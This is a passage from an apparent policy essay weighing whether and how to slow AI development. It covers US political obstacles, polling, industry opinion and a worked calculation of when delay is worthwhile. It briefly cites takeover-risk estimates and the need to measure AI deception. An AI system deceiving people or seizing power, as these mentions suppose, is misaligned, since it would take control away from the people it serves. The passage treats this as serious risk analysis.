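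The more basic problem, according to Leicht (2026) in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is that nobody has agreed on what pacing means or how to enforce it, so supporters can promise benefits it wouldn't bring, and opponents can attack measures supporters don't want. He considers a pause a blunder if developers would only resume from a worse position, but he expects governments to try some kind of pacing soon and would rather they had a workable version ready. Amodei's thresholds are a start, though he has not proposed values for them. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a similar gap in the thinking of OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who wants trusted AI systems to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

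American politics makes binding rules difficult for now. President Trump strongly opposes both pacing AI and binding regulation of it, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to forty in the House.

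The public is more favourable. Josefely cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Wiblin expects Congress to start with narrower measures that both parties support. For example, it could require companies to secure their model weights against theft before training anything more powerful. This requirement is close to Christiano's condition for ending his pause.

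Leading figures in the industry are divided. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself over safety concerns. That is some evidence that companies can act alone, but the delay put no burden on Meta's competitors and didn't bind them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make AI safe was to develop it openly. *AI 2040* also recommends openness, so the disagreement is mostly about speed. Huang's view should be treated with caution because Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect, though that doesn't make him wrong.

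### The price of waiting

Delay also postpones any benefits from AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* at Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about falling birth rates and weak productivity growth, which AI might help solve. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a slowdown would make the world poorer for nothing. Another commenter replied that even without a takeover, AI could gradually leave people powerless or concentrate power among very few of them.

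About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to lower it by about 7 points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, these thresholds are one-tenth as high.

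Christiano guesses that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover. He stresses that any such number is subjective, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Still, someone who agreed with him and thought ten years of research would cut the risk by a third should accept the delay even on the generous assumption. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should not, because the research could remove too little risk to justify the delay. The disagreement about delay is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence is without more groundwork, and only partly about when it will come.

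In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and then, if necessary, pausing briefly near the end of development, when researchers can study the relevant systems. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on someone who would otherwise die of their illness, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. His plan is close to Amodei's position, and it depends on people being able to stop at the right moment, which Christiano doubts.

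Some people also fear that a pause would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) compares them to someone on fire who refuses help putting it out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She thinks over-regulation is a tiny danger compared with doing too little, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident.

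Her answer addresses the fear that people would lose interest in AI, but not how to decide when to resume. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent funder of AI safety, wrote in *We're not ready* that even decades might not be enough, because nobody could say when the breakthroughs in alignment would come. A fixed date such as 2040 avoids having to predict them, but the research could still be unfinished by then. Ending a delay when AI is safe enough would be better, but it requires a safety test that governments and rival companies trust. Work on measuring deception and checking such tests should therefore come early in any delay, because without it nobody will know whether the rest of the delay has been useful.
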